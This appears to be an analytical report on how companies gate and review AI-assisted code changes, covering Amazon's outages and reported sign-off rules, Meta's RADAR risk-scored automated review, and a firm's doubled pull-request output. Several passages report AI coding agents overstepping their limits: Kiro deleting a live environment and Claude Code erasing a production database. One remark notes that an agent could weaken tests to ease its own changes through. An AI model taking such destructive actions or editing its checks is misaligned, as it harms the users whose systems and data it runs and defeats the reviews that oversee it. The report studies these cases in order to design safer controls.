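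Dave Treadwell, the senior vice-president in charge of the technology behind Amazon's online shop, asked staff to attend a weekly operations meeting that is normally optional. A briefing note for the meeting described a "trend of incidents" with far-reaching effects and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors, according to the Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*. Roytburg reports that the original note traced the pattern back to the third quarter, and that someone deleted the reference to AI before the meeting. It may have been deleted because the claim was unsupported or because it was embarrassing.

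Amazon replied that only one of the incidents reviewed at the meeting had involved AI tools and that none had involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon also called the cause of this incident "unrelated to AI", which is hard to reconcile with its own description, because the AI tool produced the advice that the engineer followed.

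The reply also covers only a few outages from about a week, whereas the briefing note described a trend over months. Amazon could be right about that week even if AI-assisted changes caused earlier incidents. Its statement also does not identify the outage that followed the wiki advice. Some coverage treats it as the six-hour failure, but this is unconfirmed.

### Whether Amazon required senior sign-off

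The reported rule comes from one sentence in the Financial Times story, which attributes it to Treadwell's briefing note. In one copy of the story, junior and mid-level engineers "require" senior sign-off for AI-assisted changes. In the excerpt in Briefly's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes*, they "will now require" it. The second wording means the requirement is new, but the first could describe an existing practice. Amazon says the newspaper corrected some of its initial assertions, and this may be one of them.

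Amazon said in a statement that reports of new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools are false. Rogelberg reports that the company also said junior and mid-level engineers do not need a senior colleague to sign off on AI-assisted changes. Even so, The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* and Wharton's *Governing AI Agents* both present the extra review as fact. Amazon may have proposed the requirement but never adopted it, which would explain both the leaked note and the denial, though nobody has confirmed this.

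### The 90-day reset

There is better evidence for a different gate, a requirement that engineers get two reviews and document their changes before deployment. NDTV, citing a Business Insider report based on internal documents, reports that this was part of a 90-day "code safety reset" covering 335 "Tier-1" systems, the ones that directly affect retail customers. The requirement fits the "controlled friction" that, according to Roytburg, Treadwell planned for deployments to the most critical parts of the shop.

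The reset reportedly applied to changes based on the system they touched, regardless of whether a person or an AI wrote them. That may explain how Amazon could ask for more reviews while denying that it had added approval requirements for engineers who use AI. A two-reviewer rule on critical systems applies to all engineers, whether or not they use AI.

There seems to be no public account of how the reset ended or whether it reduced outages. If it began around the time of the March meeting, it would have run until early June. Even a fall in incidents would be weak evidence that it worked, because Amazon introduced the reset after an unusually bad week and the following weeks would probably have been better anyway. Reports of trouble on Black Friday don't show whether it worked either. One outage tracker counted 1,452 complaints in an hour, compared with the usual 62, but International Business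 Times' *Amazon Down On Black Friday?* notes that Amazon had not confirmed a cause or the scale of any disruption.

In June, GeekWire reported that Amazon was also moving testing to when code is written, so that agents could check their work before it reached production. Swami Sivasubramanian, who runs AWS's agentic AI division, described spending four nights supervising Kiro as it tried to rebuild an old piece of AWS infrastructure. On the fifth night, he wrote a proper specification and gave the agent a way to test its output, and it finished in about two hours. He never released the result, so the story is about the speed of a light loop and provides no evidence about reliability in production.

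In an October memo, senior engineers told staff that Amazon should judge them by long-term outcomes. The memo, which appears in *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer* (Terkowitz, 2026), calls measures such as AI usage and the number of code changes deeply flawed, but says they currently correlate well with useful output. *Amazon rewrites its software engineering playbook for an era when AI writes* (Bishop, 2026) likewise reports that the revised job guidelines put results for customers ahead of AI use. The emphasis has shifted since February, when employees told the Financial Times that Amazon was closely tracking a target for 80% of developers to use AI for coding at least once a week.

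### Would a senior reviewer have caught the failures?

A second person would probably have stopped the Kiro deletion if the agent had needed approval for that specific action. Even a junior engineer could question a plan to delete a live environment. But a reviewer who reads only code changes might never have seen the plan, because the harm came from an action on a running system. Narrower permissions would have been more dependable, because they would have blocked the deletion even if nobody noticed the mistake in time.

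Something similar happened to Alexey Grigorev, an engineer using the coding agent Claude Code to update a website. A setup mistake on a new laptop gave the automation wrong information about what was safe to delete, and it erased the production system, including a database with years of course data. He recovered the data with help from AWS support. According to Nolan (2026), in *An AI agent destroyed this coder’s entire database*, he concluded that letting the agent both make and execute the changes had removed the safety checks that should have prevented the deletion.

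In the wiki incident, a senior engineer might have known that the page was out of date, or might have trusted it too, in which case their approval would have added nothing. The reported rule may not even have applied, because if an engineer asks an AI tool a question and then makes the change by hand, nothing in the code shows that AI was involved. Correcting the wiki is a more direct remedy, and Amazon says it updated its internal guidance.

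Amazon said its systems had allowed the engineer's error to have a broader impact than it should have. A staged rollout, or a limit on how many systems one action can affect, would have addressed this even if every reviewer had missed the bad advice.

Too little is public about the six-hour outage to say whether a reviewer could have spotted the fault. If Amazon is right that it involved no AI-written code, a gate for AI-written code would not have applied to it. A staged rollout might have limited the damage here too.

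The largest outage of the period, a 15-hour AWS failure in October 2025, was also unrelated to AI-written code. It took many other companies' services offline. Hall (2026), in *AI code quality*, traces it to a race condition, a fault that appears only when steps happen in an unlucky order, in the automation that managed the internet addresses of an AWS database service. The fault erased the service's address in one region. Reviewing new changes would have helped only if a reviewer had found the flaw when the automation itself was reviewed.

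### Authorship or blast radius

In the cost rule, knowing who or what wrote a change mainly helps a team estimate p, the chance of a defect, while knowing what the change can break helps it estimate L, the loss. L usually varies much more than p. A fault in an internal dashboard may cost a few hundred dollars, while one in the checkout of a large shop may cost millions.

Nolan cites an analysis by CodeRabbit, a code review company, of 470 open-source pull requests in which AI-authored code had about 1.7 times as many issues as human-written code. Most of those issues may be far too small to cause an outage. But suppose the ratio holds for serious defects, so that 2% of human-written changes and 3.4% of AI-written ones contain one. If a senior review costs $100 and catches half of these defects, it pays for itself when a defect would cost at least $10,000 in a human-written change, or about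 $5,900 in an AI-written one. Authorship therefore affects whether a change should get the review only when a defect would cost between $5,900 and $10,000.

The reported rule also depends on the author's seniority. A reasonable argument for this is that less experienced engineers may trust an agent's output too readily, which Orosz suggests as a possible cause of the outages. But Nolan also cites a July 2025 survey by the cloud company Fastly, which found that senior engineers ship nearly 2.5 times as much AI-generated code as junior ones. If Amazon's engineers are similar, the rule would exempt those who ship the most AI-generated code.

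An authorship gate is also difficult to enforce. "AI-assisted" could mean anything from accepting a suggested line to letting an agent write the whole change. If most developers use AI every week, a broad definition covers nearly every change, while a narrow one misses cases such as the wiki advice. Engineers would also have a reason not to mention AI if mentioning it meant waiting for a senior colleague. A team can, however, list its critical systems in advance, and its deployment software can check each change against that list without relying on anyone's honesty.

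But a list of critical systems has gaps too. The retail reset would not have covered Cost Explorer, which belongs to AWS. So a gate based on a change's consequences also needs to cover dangerous actions, such as deleting data or changing permissions, wherever they occur. Such a gate can also fail when a team underestimates how much a change could affect, as Amazon's account of the wiki incident suggests happened there. It helps to have the deployment system enforce limits, because they apply even when the estimate is wrong.

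Wharton's report recommends senior review for AI-assisted changes that affect revenue, compliance or customer experience. This is more selective than reviewing all AI-assisted work, but a human-written change to the checkout would skip the review even though a defect there would do just as much damage. Authorship is better used as one of several factors that determine how much checking a high-risk change gets. Meta's RADAR, which uses a risk score, is closer to this.

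### The load on senior engineers

When reports of the sign-off rule appeared, Amazon had cut about 30,000 corporate jobs since October 2025. Several engineers told the Financial Times that the job cuts had left their units with more incidents each day that needed a rapid response. Amazon disputes that the cuts caused more outages. PC Gamer's *Amazon owns up to needing more human oversight over AI code* quotes a longstanding employee who called the daily workload "untenable".

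Suppose a senior engineer supports six colleagues who each submit five AI-assisted changes a day. At 15 minutes per review, approving all 30 takes seven and a half hours, nearly the whole working day. If only changes to critical systems needed approval, and these were one in ten, the engineer could spend an hour on each of the three and still have most of the day left. If faster agents doubled the number of changes, reviewing all of them would take 15 hours a day, while reviewing only the critical ones would take six.

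Those hours come from people who are already repairing AI output. In the Fastly survey, nearly 30% of senior engineers said fixing AI output used up most of the time they had saved, compared with 17% of junior engineers. An Amazon engineer told Nolan that people were becoming so reliant on AI that they had stopped reviewing code altogether. If that is at all common, requiring review of every AI-assisted change could produce more approvals without much more reading. The later case of a company that doubled its pull requests bears directly on this risk. Any competent colleague can approve a destructive action like Kiro's, which leaves senior engineers more time for changes that only someone with long experience of the system can judge.

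## Meta's RADAR and the choice of which changes a human reads

Meta uses predicted risk to help decide which code changes a person has to read. Its RADAR system (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review) picks out changes that look safe, has an AI model review them, and can merge them without human review. People still review the rest.

Meta built RADAR because reviewers were falling behind. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* reports that in one year the number of changes per developer rose by 51% and the number of lines of code per human-merged change rose by 105.9%. If both figures apply to the same work, each developer now produces about three times as much code. Meta attributes more than 80% of the increase to AI agents. The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell, and some large groups had thousands of changes waiting for review.

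### From submission to merge

Suppose an AI agent submits a change that deletes a function nothing calls any more. RADAR first classifies the change by its author, because people and bots take different routes, and it also distinguishes between kinds of bot. A deterministic codemod applies a fixed rewriting rule across a codebase, while an AI codemod has a language model write each edit. RACER is Meta's tool for handing routine coding jobs to an agent. Each job follows a runbook, a prewritten prompt for one type of task, such as removing dead code. At the time of the study, Meta was merging about 3,000 RACER changes a week, 59% of them without human revisions.

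RADAR then excludes changes that a person must review, however safe they look. These include open-source code, code that falls under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act (a US law on company accounts) and code that already requires additional reviews. For human-written changes, RADAR also excludes drafts, changes that a reviewer has already rejected, and changes that contain certain phrases or touch certain files. The author must have either an eligible job or more than ten changes in the past year. The author must also have an on-call rotation, presumably so that someone can be reached if the change breaks something.

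The next gate is the Diff Risk Score, a model's estimate of how likely a change is to cause a production incident. By default, Meta requires a human-written change to score among the safest 5%. Changes from a bot without an established record must be in the safest 20%, and changes from a runbook on Meta's list of proven sources must be in the safest 50%.

People face the strictest limit, probably in part because a runbook does the same narrow job repeatedly, whereas an engineer's next change could be anything. Each organisation within Meta can also set its own limits. One has relaxed its limit for bots so far that the score effectively blocks none of their changes, and it relies on the AI review instead.

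In that review, a language model reads the code and sorts each edit into predefined categories. Safe categories include formatting, added tests and dead-code removal, so the deleted function should qualify. Risk signals include a suspected bug, a security hole or a large structural change. A change passes only if it shows no risk signal and the model rates its own confidence at 8 out of 10 or higher. The paper doesn't report how often changes rated 8 turn out to be faulty. If an AI agent wrote the change, the reviewing model may make the same mistakes as the agent.

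The next layer is deterministic validation, automatic checks that always give the same result for the same code. The paper gives few details about them, but for human-written changes, the automatic build and test results must be in an allowed state.

A bot's change that passes every check still waits a set time before it merges, during which a person can reject it. The delay helps only if someone looks at the change, and the paper doesn't say how often anyone does. For a change by a human author, RADAR Verification lets the author merge at once and have a colleague review it afterwards. If the change also meets stricter criteria, it gets RADAR Approval and needs no human review. The author can still choose to wait for a reviewer.

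### Vetting the generator instead of each change

Meta approves a deterministic codemod once and then accepts its changes automatically, without a risk score or an AI review. Suppose Meta renames a function and swaps the order of its two arguments, and a codemod updates 10,000 calls to match. The codemod's rule always changes the same code in the same way, so a reviewer who has checked the rule, including how it treats unusual calls, knows most of what 10,000 separate reviews would reveal. Those reviews would take 833 hours at five minutes each, while checking the rule might take two hours.

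But a deterministic rule can still be wrong. If this one mishandles calls that pass their arguments by name, it will break every such call. RADAR also sets no daily limit on codemods, so one oversight in the original review could lead to hundreds of faulty changes. It makes sense to try the rule on a varied sample of real code before approving it, and to release its changes in stages.

A language model may turn the same instruction into different edits in different files, so a reviewer who approves the prompt learns much less about any one edit. RADAR therefore checks each AI-generated change, and also checks the track record of each RACER runbook.

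| Source of the change | Limit on the risk score | AI review of each change | What Meta vets beforehand | Daily cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | Safest 5% by default | Yes | The author's role and experience | No |
| Deterministic codemod | None | No | The codemod | No |
| AI codemod | Safest 20% | Yes | The codemod's configuration | No |
| RACER runbook | Safest 20%, or 50% if on the list of proven sources | Yes | The runbook's last 60 days | Yes |

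For RADAR to accept it, a runbook must have merged a minimum number of changes over the previous 60 days and caused no production incidents, and people must have rejected or reverted few of its changes. RADAR can therefore accept one runbook and block another that makes identical edits, if the second has a history of reverts.

The paper doesn't give the minimum number of changes, which determines how strong the evidence from a clean record is. *A Preliminary Study on Explaining Risk of Code Changes* (Liu, Jabre and colleagues, 2026) reports that about two in every thousand changes at Meta cause an outage. A runbook with that rate would have an 82% chance of making 100 changes without an outage. By the 3/*n* bound, it takes about 1,500 clean changes to show with 95% confidence that a runbook is safer than average. At 3,000 changes a week, RACER's whole output over 60 days would bring only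 17 runbooks to that number. Reverts and rejections are probably more informative for most runbooks, because they happen more often than outages.

A track record also applies only to the generator whose changes it covers. If Meta replaces the language model behind a runbook, the old record may not predict how well the new model's changes will turn out.

Meta limits each runbook to between 10 and 2,000 merged changes a day, depending on its record. The stated purpose is to stop one runbook from flooding the merge queue, but the cap also limits how many changes need reverting if a runbook makes bad edits for a day before anyone notices. Meta permanently blocks some runbooks that have caused incidents or that work on sensitive code. It also excludes any runbook with "test" in its name, so that no agent changes the test infrastructure without a person reviewing the change. This is a sensible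 precaution, because an agent that weakens a test also weakens the gate for later changes.

### How well the risk score finds dangerous changes

Meta first used the score to relax its code freezes, periods such as the Black Friday shopping season when it blocked most changes from merging. Before it had a score, Meta asked experts to list the most important parts of the codebase and held back changes to those, the same approach discussed in the Amazon case. *Leveraging Risk Models to Improve Productivity for Effective Code Un-Freeze at Scale* (Mockus, Abreu and colleagues, 2025) reports that these lists did only slightly better than chance: they would have held back 27.3% of past changes and caught 38% of those that caused incidents. A statistical model that scored each change would have caught 60.8% while holding back the same number. A list cannot distinguish a corrected comment in a critical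 file from a rewrite of that file.

Meta used this model during a winter holiday freeze and held back 16% of changes. It merged 42% more changes than in the previous year's freeze and had 52% fewer outages. That is about two-thirds fewer outages per merged change, though other things at Meta will also have changed between the two winters.

*Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (Abreu, Murali and colleagues, 2024) tested the score on 181,052 changes from the second half of 2023, 305 of which had caused incidents. The production model at the time was a logistic regression that used about a dozen facts about each change, such as how many files it touched, how experienced its author was and whether the same files had caused incidents before. Holding back the riskiest 5% of changes would have caught 18.7% of the incident-causing ones, compared with 27.9% for holding back 10% and 84.6% for holding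 back 50%.

As the gate widens, each extra change it holds back is less likely to be one that would cause an incident. The table shows this for the regression and for a language model that Abreu and colleagues trained on Meta's past changes. Holding back changes at random would catch one incident-causing change for about every 590 held back.

| Changes, ranked by risk | Incident-causing changes found by the regression | Changes held back for each one found: regression | Changes held back for each one found: language model |
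|---|---|---|---|
| Riskiest 5% | 57 | 160 | 110 |
| Next 5% | 28 | 320 | 180 |
| Next 40% | 173 | 420 | 510 |
| Safest 50% | 47 | 1,930 | 2,580 |

With the regression, holding back the second-riskiest 5% of changes finds half as many dangerous ones as holding back the riskiest 5%, and the safest half yields only a twelfth as many per change held back. If holding back a change costs $50 (an invented figure), finding one dangerous change costs about $8,000 in the riskiest 5% and $96,000 in the safest half. By the cost rule, a team should hold back more changes when incidents become more expensive. Meta did roughly this, holding back 5% of changes at weekends, when fewer engineers are around to fix things, and 50% in periods such as Black Friday.

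These figures count the dangerous changes that the gate would have stopped, but stopping a change may not prevent the incident, because a developer could merge the same faulty code after the freeze ended on Monday.

After training on which past changes had caused incidents, the language model would have caught 26.2%, 42.3% and 88.5% of incident-causing changes at the three levels. Without that training, a classifier built on the same language model did worse than the regression. Amazon's video service reported a similar result in *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (2026), where a model built on measurements of the changed code scored 0.846 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and the best language model without such measurements scored 0.261.

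Meta has since put the score to more uses, 19 by 2025, and credits it with eliminating major code freezes (Meta, 2025). At one partner event in 2024, the score let engineers merge more than 10,000 changes that a freeze would have blocked. Meta is also building models for configuration changes, the kind that preceded Cloudflare's two outages. The version that Liu and colleagues describe runs on a larger language model, Llama3-70B. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* gives catching 60% of incident-causing changes by flagging 10% of all changes only as an example of what Meta optimises the score for, so the 42.3% from 2024 is safer to rely on.

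Engineers also want to know why a change got a high score. Liu and colleagues tried to show them by highlighting the code with the most influence on the model's output, measured by its attention weights. They tested this on changes that had caused outages, in which experts had marked the faulty lines. The two highest-ranked blocks made up about a quarter of each change on average and included a faulty line 53.85% of the time. Judging by the percentages, the test set seems to have had only about 26 changes.

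When Meta added the highlights to its review tool, 48 of the 55 pieces of feedback were negative, though people who send feedback aren't a random sample. Users complained about highlighted test files and boilerplate. The method also can't distinguish code that raised the score from code that lowered it. A reviewer who read only the highlighted blocks would have missed the fault in nearly half of the test cases.

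### What half a million automated reviews show

By the time of the paper, RADAR had reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720 of them, or 62%. It was reviewing up to 25,000 a day. The revert rate for changes it reviewed was one third of the rate for other changes, and the production incident rate was one fiftieth.

RADAR selects changes that were already unlikely to cause trouble, so we can't conclude that it makes changes 50 times safer. Selection alone can make a large difference. In the 2023 data, the half of changes that the regression ranked as safest caused 47 incidents and the other half caused 258, a more than fivefold gap, even though both halves were reviewed the same way. With the language model's ranking, the gap is nearly eightfold.

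RADAR selects more strictly than that. It accepts only the safest 5% of most engineers' changes, excludes sensitive code, and favours edits such as formatting and dead-code removal. Human reviewers get everything else, including the hardest work. Some of the fiftyfold gap may come from the AI reviewer catching real faults, but the published figures can't separate that effect from the effect of selecting safer changes. The paper acknowledges that its comparisons are observational.

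The choice of denominator may also make RADAR's revert and incident rates look too low. The paper calculates both rates over all the changes RADAR reviewed, but RADAR didn't merge 38% of them. Some of those may have merged later after a human review, but any that never merged could not cause an incident or need a revert. If none of them merged, RADAR's rates per merged change would be about 1.6 times as high. Its revert rate would then be roughly half that of other changes, and its incident rate roughly one thirty-first.

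A team needs to know how many more defects would escape if people stopped reading these changes. The paper's only evidence on this is in a footnote. Experts examined every production incident and, though the wording is rather unclear, seem to have concluded that a human reviewer would not have caught any of them. They probably had few incidents to examine. If other changes cause two incidents per thousand, one fiftieth of that rate would mean about 21 incidents among the 535,290 changes. The experts also judged after the fact, and they looked only at incidents, so their conclusion doesn't cover defects that did less damage.

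A better test would send a random half of the changes RADAR approved to human reviewers as well. Comparing incidents between the two groups would be slow, since even 500,000 changes in each group might produce only about 20 incidents. But Meta could count the real defects the reviewers found, which would provide an answer much sooner.

Meta has also loosened the risk limit from the safest 25% of changes to the safest 50%. According to the paper, this increased the share of changes RADAR approved without making them less safe. The paper gives an approval rate of 60.31% under the new limit but no earlier rate for comparison. It also reports the same overall revert and incident ratios as before, not separate ones for the newly eligible changes. Those are the riskiest changes RADAR now accepts, and a problem among them could easily go unnoticed in an average over half a million changes.

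The paper says that the median time from submitting a change to closing it was "over 330%" lower with RADAR than with human review. This can't be literally true, because a time can't fall by more than 100%. DX's newsletter article *what are code reviews even for* interprets the figure as 3.3 times faster, a reduction of about 70%. It could also mean that human-reviewed changes took 330% longer than RADAR's, which would make the reduction 77%. The paper doesn't give the times themselves. It also reports that the median time that changes spent waiting for and undergoing review was 35% lower.

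Selection affects these times as well, because people would probably have reviewed many of the simple changes quickly. But some of the saving is likely real, since a change that needs no human reviewer doesn't have to wait for one. Skipping human review also leaves reviewers more time for other changes.

Engineers also learn about each other's work through code review, so they may learn less when they read less of the code. The paper considers this trade-off favourable for now because the changes RADAR handles differ from the ones people usually review, but it warns that the trade-off could become less favourable as RADAR takes on more.

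### Extra reviewers for the riskiest changes

Meta has better evidence about its riskiest changes, because it ran a randomised trial on them. Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues (2026), in *Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale*, studied 15,794 changes that scored in the riskiest 5%. Over five weeks, about half went through normal review. For the other half, Meta's software assigned an additional reviewer who knew the code or often worked with the author.

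A warning appeared if the author of one of these changes tried to merge it without approval from that reviewer or another highly recommended colleague. The author could get past the warning by giving a reason, or clear it by adding a way to switch the new code off quickly.

The extra reviewers led to more discussion and revision. Changes in the treated group received 6.18% more comments and went through 4.89% more versions. Their authors abandoned 13.09% more of them, and 9.56% more ended with a score below the high-risk threshold. These percentages are relative to the control group, and the paper doesn't give the underlying rates. How often reviewers rejected a change did not differ significantly between the groups.

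The time from submission to merge rose by only 0.45%, or about 13 minutes for a change that would otherwise take two days. Active reading time rose by less than 1%, which suggests that many of the additional reviewers did very little or replaced reading someone else would have done. The number of people commenting rose by only 5.63%, and it would have risen much more if every additional reviewer had left a comment.

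It's harder to say whether the changes became safer. A lower final score could mean that the author fixed a real problem, or only that they wrote a fuller test plan without changing the code. Meta's tool recommends fuller test plans for high-risk changes, and the language model reads the test plan when it calculates the score. The tool also recommends smaller changes, and splitting a risky change in two could bring both parts below the threshold while the same code still reaches production. Some of the abandoned changes may have come back in this form. Others may have been bad ideas, or useful work that someone gave up on.

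Counting incidents would avoid these problems, but Paraspatki and colleagues don't report incident counts. In the 2023 data, a little under 1% of the changes the language model rated in the riskiest 5% caused incidents. At that rate, each half of the trial would include about 70 incident-causing changes, and the two totals could easily differ by about 20 by chance. The trial could therefore have detected a fall in incidents of a third or more, but not a fall of a tenth. Paraspatki and colleagues describe their measures as proxies and plan to study longer-term outcomes.

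Engineers had complained that the software often chose the wrong reviewer, so Meta built a new version that gave more weight to recent and substantial work with the author and the files. A second trial compared the new version with the old one for two weeks, on 5,372 changes from the riskiest 2.5%. Reviewers recommended by the new version left 9.94% more comments and accepted 7.77% more changes. Total reading time rose by 10.79%, but there was no significant difference in how many versions each change went through or how many changes ended up below the high-risk threshold. Meta adopted the new version for the riskiest 5% of changes.

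## A company that doubled its pull requests, and what happened to review

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized business software company told its engineers to double their productivity within a year by using AI. The company measured productivity by merged pull requests per engineer per month, and reached its target in the tenth month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses the company's records to examine how this happened and how it affected code review. The paper doesn't name the company, which supplied data but took no part in the analysis.

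The company was a favourable place to try AI coding tools. It paid for commercial tools without limiting their use, and many of its repositories were new. He et al. regard their estimates as closer to an upper bound than to an industry average.

### How the study measured the effect of AI

The records cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Usage logs show when each developer started using Cursor or Claude Code, the company's two main AI coding tools. Early adopters submitted far more pull requests than their colleagues even before they had the tools, so comparing users with non-users would be misleading.

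He and colleagues instead compare each developer's output before and after adopting AI, then adjust for the change over the same months among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same. Suppose a developer goes from 20 pull requests a month to 26 after adopting AI, while these coworkers go from 20 to 22. The developer's output rose by 30% and the coworkers' by 10%, so the estimated effect of AI is 1.3/1.1, or an increase of about 18%. Economists call this method difference-in-differences.

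The regression models the logarithm of a developer's monthly pull requests as *a* + *m* + *b* × Adopted, where *a* is the developer's usual level, *m* covers whatever affected everyone that month, and Adopted is 1 in months when the developer used AI and 0 otherwise. The estimate of *b* was 0.201, or about 22% more pull requests, since e^0.201 is 1.22. That average combines the first months of use with later ones. When He and colleagues separated the two, output rose by about 12% at adoption and kept rising with accumulated use, to about 46% above the earlier level by April 2026. The company's raw average rose more, from 21.2 to 44.3 pull requests per active developer, but that increase includes the effects of everything else that changed.

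These estimates show the effect of AI only if adopters would otherwise have followed the same trend as their colleagues. Nobody assigned the tools at random, so this may be false. A developer might start using Claude Code in the same month as she joins a new project with many easy features to build, and the regression would attribute the whole increase to AI. Output was flat in the months before adoption, which suggests that adopters weren't already speeding up, but this doesn't rule out a change that began at the same time as AI use. The gain from accumulated use is even harder to interpret, because developers who get more done also accumulate more AI-written code.

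The estimated average gain also depends on the statistical method, ranging from 14% to 42%. AI probably did raise output, but neither of the two strictest methods gives a result that is significant at the usual 5% level.

Engineers don't seem to have split their work into smaller pieces, although a target like this also gives them a reason to. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, and the share with ten lines or fewer fell from 31% to 22%. Reviewers therefore had more and longer changes to read.

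### Twice the load per reviewer

By April 2026, the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored. The total number of pull requests had grown 3.1-fold since early 2025, while the number of reviewers had grown 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

The table shows how review changed. The last column combines the shares with the growth in volume, so it is approximate.

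| What the change received | Share before | Share by the end | Growth in the number of such changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% | 1.7 times |
| Human approval without a comment | 50% | 47% | 2.9 times |
| No human review | 11% | 32% | 9 times |
| AI review, with or without a human one | 19% | 84% | 14 times |

The share of changes reviewed by a human fell from 89% to 68%, but people didn't review less in total. The median reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers are probably reading each change less closely, although some may read a change carefully and approve it without comment.

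These figures are weaker evidence about cause than the output estimates. They describe one company before and after, with no comparison group, and late in the study the company began sending some changes through AI review and automatic approval.

The company seems to have dealt with the backlog and recovered its overall speed by sending fewer changes through careful review. Before the surge, the slowest tenth of changes that received written human feedback took more than about 63 hours from first commit to merge. That threshold peaked near 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026, so careful review remained slower than before. For all merged changes, the equivalent threshold peaked at about 66 hours and then fell.

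Among changes that people reviewed, He and colleagues compared AI-authored ones with others by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. The AI-authored changes took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge and drew 9% more comments, but went through no more rounds of revision. Reviewers may have paid closer attention to them, or the changes may have been more complex in ways that size doesn't capture.

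### What a flat revert rate shows

The merge rate fell gradually from 91% to 85%, and the share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly. The merge rate is poor evidence of quality here because the review process had changed, and if reviewers approve more readily, more bad changes get merged.

Reverts are better evidence because they happen after the merge. If thinner review had let through many more obviously broken changes, engineers should have reverted a larger share of merged changes. He and his colleagues conclude that quality didn't suddenly collapse, which seems fair, and acknowledge that they can't rule out other harms.

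But the number of reverts can rise even when the share of pull requests reverted stays flat. He and colleagues estimate that each developer's reverts rose about 1.4-fold with AI use, while their pull requests rose 1.8-fold, so the share fell even though the company undid more changes. Failures affect customers, and a smaller share doesn't help them if the total number goes up.

A revert also happens only if someone notices a fault, traces it to a particular change and decides to undo the change rather than patch it. Engineers often patch, especially when later work depends on the faulty code. Bug-fix pull requests per developer rose 2.6-fold, more than the 2.1-fold rise in new features. Some of those fixes may repair defects in AI-written code, and others may clear old bugs that nobody had time for. Without the company's issue tracker, He and colleagues couldn't tell the two kinds apart.

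The researchers did check whether developers opened more bug fixes in the week after merging an AI-authored change. Developers did, but they also opened about as many extra feature changes, so they may just have been busier. The check is crude because, after 45.5% of all changes, the same developer opened a fix in the same repository within a week, whether or not the two were related. A modest rise in fixes caused by AI-written defects could easily go unnoticed among so many unrelated ones.

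Some kinds of damage would not lead to a revert within the study period. Code with a missing permission check works for honest users, so the flaw may go unnoticed until an attacker finds it. Duplicated logic can make every later change take a little longer without any one change being clearly at fault. Since the heaviest AI use came in the last few months, slow problems had little time to appear. Thinner review might also lower the revert rate, because people who haven't read the code are less likely to notice when it is faulty.

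Revert counts can't measure whether review still helps developers mentor authors or keep up with the codebase. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, surveyed developers at a large software company in July and August 2026. Of those asked to compare review with the period before AI-assisted coding, 62% agreed that it now felt less like a chance to mentor authors, and 19% disagreed. They were more evenly divided on whether it had become less useful for keeping up with the codebase, with 43% agreeing and 38% disagreeing. These are impressions, and only about 9% of the people invited responded.

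### The Claude Code bug

In April 2026, Anthropic traced complaints about its coding agent, Claude Code, to three changes it had made. Fortune (2026) reported that some users had cancelled their subscriptions and that a senior AI executive at the chipmaker AMD had called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks". Anthropic had deliberately lowered the default setting for how long the model reasons and instructed it to write less, and both choices turned out badly. The third change contained a bug.

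Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation, so the model can see why it made each edit. On March 26, Anthropic released a change to make it cheaper to resume a session that had been idle for more than an hour. The change was supposed to delete the old reasoning once, when the user came back, but it did so on every turn for the rest of the session. The agent kept working with less and less record of why it had done things, and users noticed that it had become forgetful and repetitive.

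According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, this change had passed several human and automated code reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests, automated verification and use by the company's own staff. But the bug appeared only after a session had been idle for an hour, which a test has to set up deliberately. An unrelated change to how the tool displayed reasoning also suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so engineers missed it even when they tested the public version. As with the correlated misses discussed earlier, several checks add much less protection than one might expect when they all miss the same condition.

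Anthropic later reran its AI reviewer on the faulty pull requests with the other repositories needed to understand them. Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug, but the older Opus 4.6 didn't. This suggests that a reviewer needs both the surrounding code and enough ability to use it. The result is weak evidence about future bugs, though, because Anthropic already knew these pull requests contained one and doesn't say how many false alarms the same setup raises on sound code. The company now plans to give its reviewer access to more repositories and to have more staff use the exact version customers get.

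The case also shows that revert counts can miss defects. Anthropic reverted the two deliberate choices but says it fixed the bug in a new version, released 15 days after the faulty one. A count of reverts would probably include the two choices but not the bug, which got past every check.

### Did the lost human review matter?

One could reply that the company lost little because the human review it gave up wasn't catching much. *The End of Code Review* makes this argument about code review in general. Half of the company's changes were already being approved without comment before the target, and the revert rate stayed flat, as one would expect if those approvals were mostly a formality.

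The breakdown of reviews only partly supports this. Silent approvals remained at about half of all changes, and nearly all of the fall in coverage came from reviews with written comments. Reviewers still wrote more of those in total, so the extra changes mostly went without written human feedback. The company may have lost very little if reviewers saved their comments for the changes that needed them most, but it could have lost a lot if they commented on whatever they had time to read. He and colleagues don't report which changes reviewers commented on. As with RADAR, having people review a random sample of the skipped changes would help show how much was lost.

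A 2014 study by McIntosh and colleagues, cited in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026), found that the level of participation in code review predicts defects after release. But code that gets plenty of discussion may also come from teams that are more careful in other ways, and the study predates AI reviewers.

### AI reviewers in open source

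The 84% coverage figure counts changes that received an AI review, whether or not the review improved them. In open-source projects, much AI feedback seems to have little effect. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier analysis in which developers addressed 60% of comments from people but only between 0.9% and 19.2% of those from AI reviewers. Developers may ignore correct comments too, since a bot is easier to ignore than a colleague, and any defects those comments point out then remain in the code.

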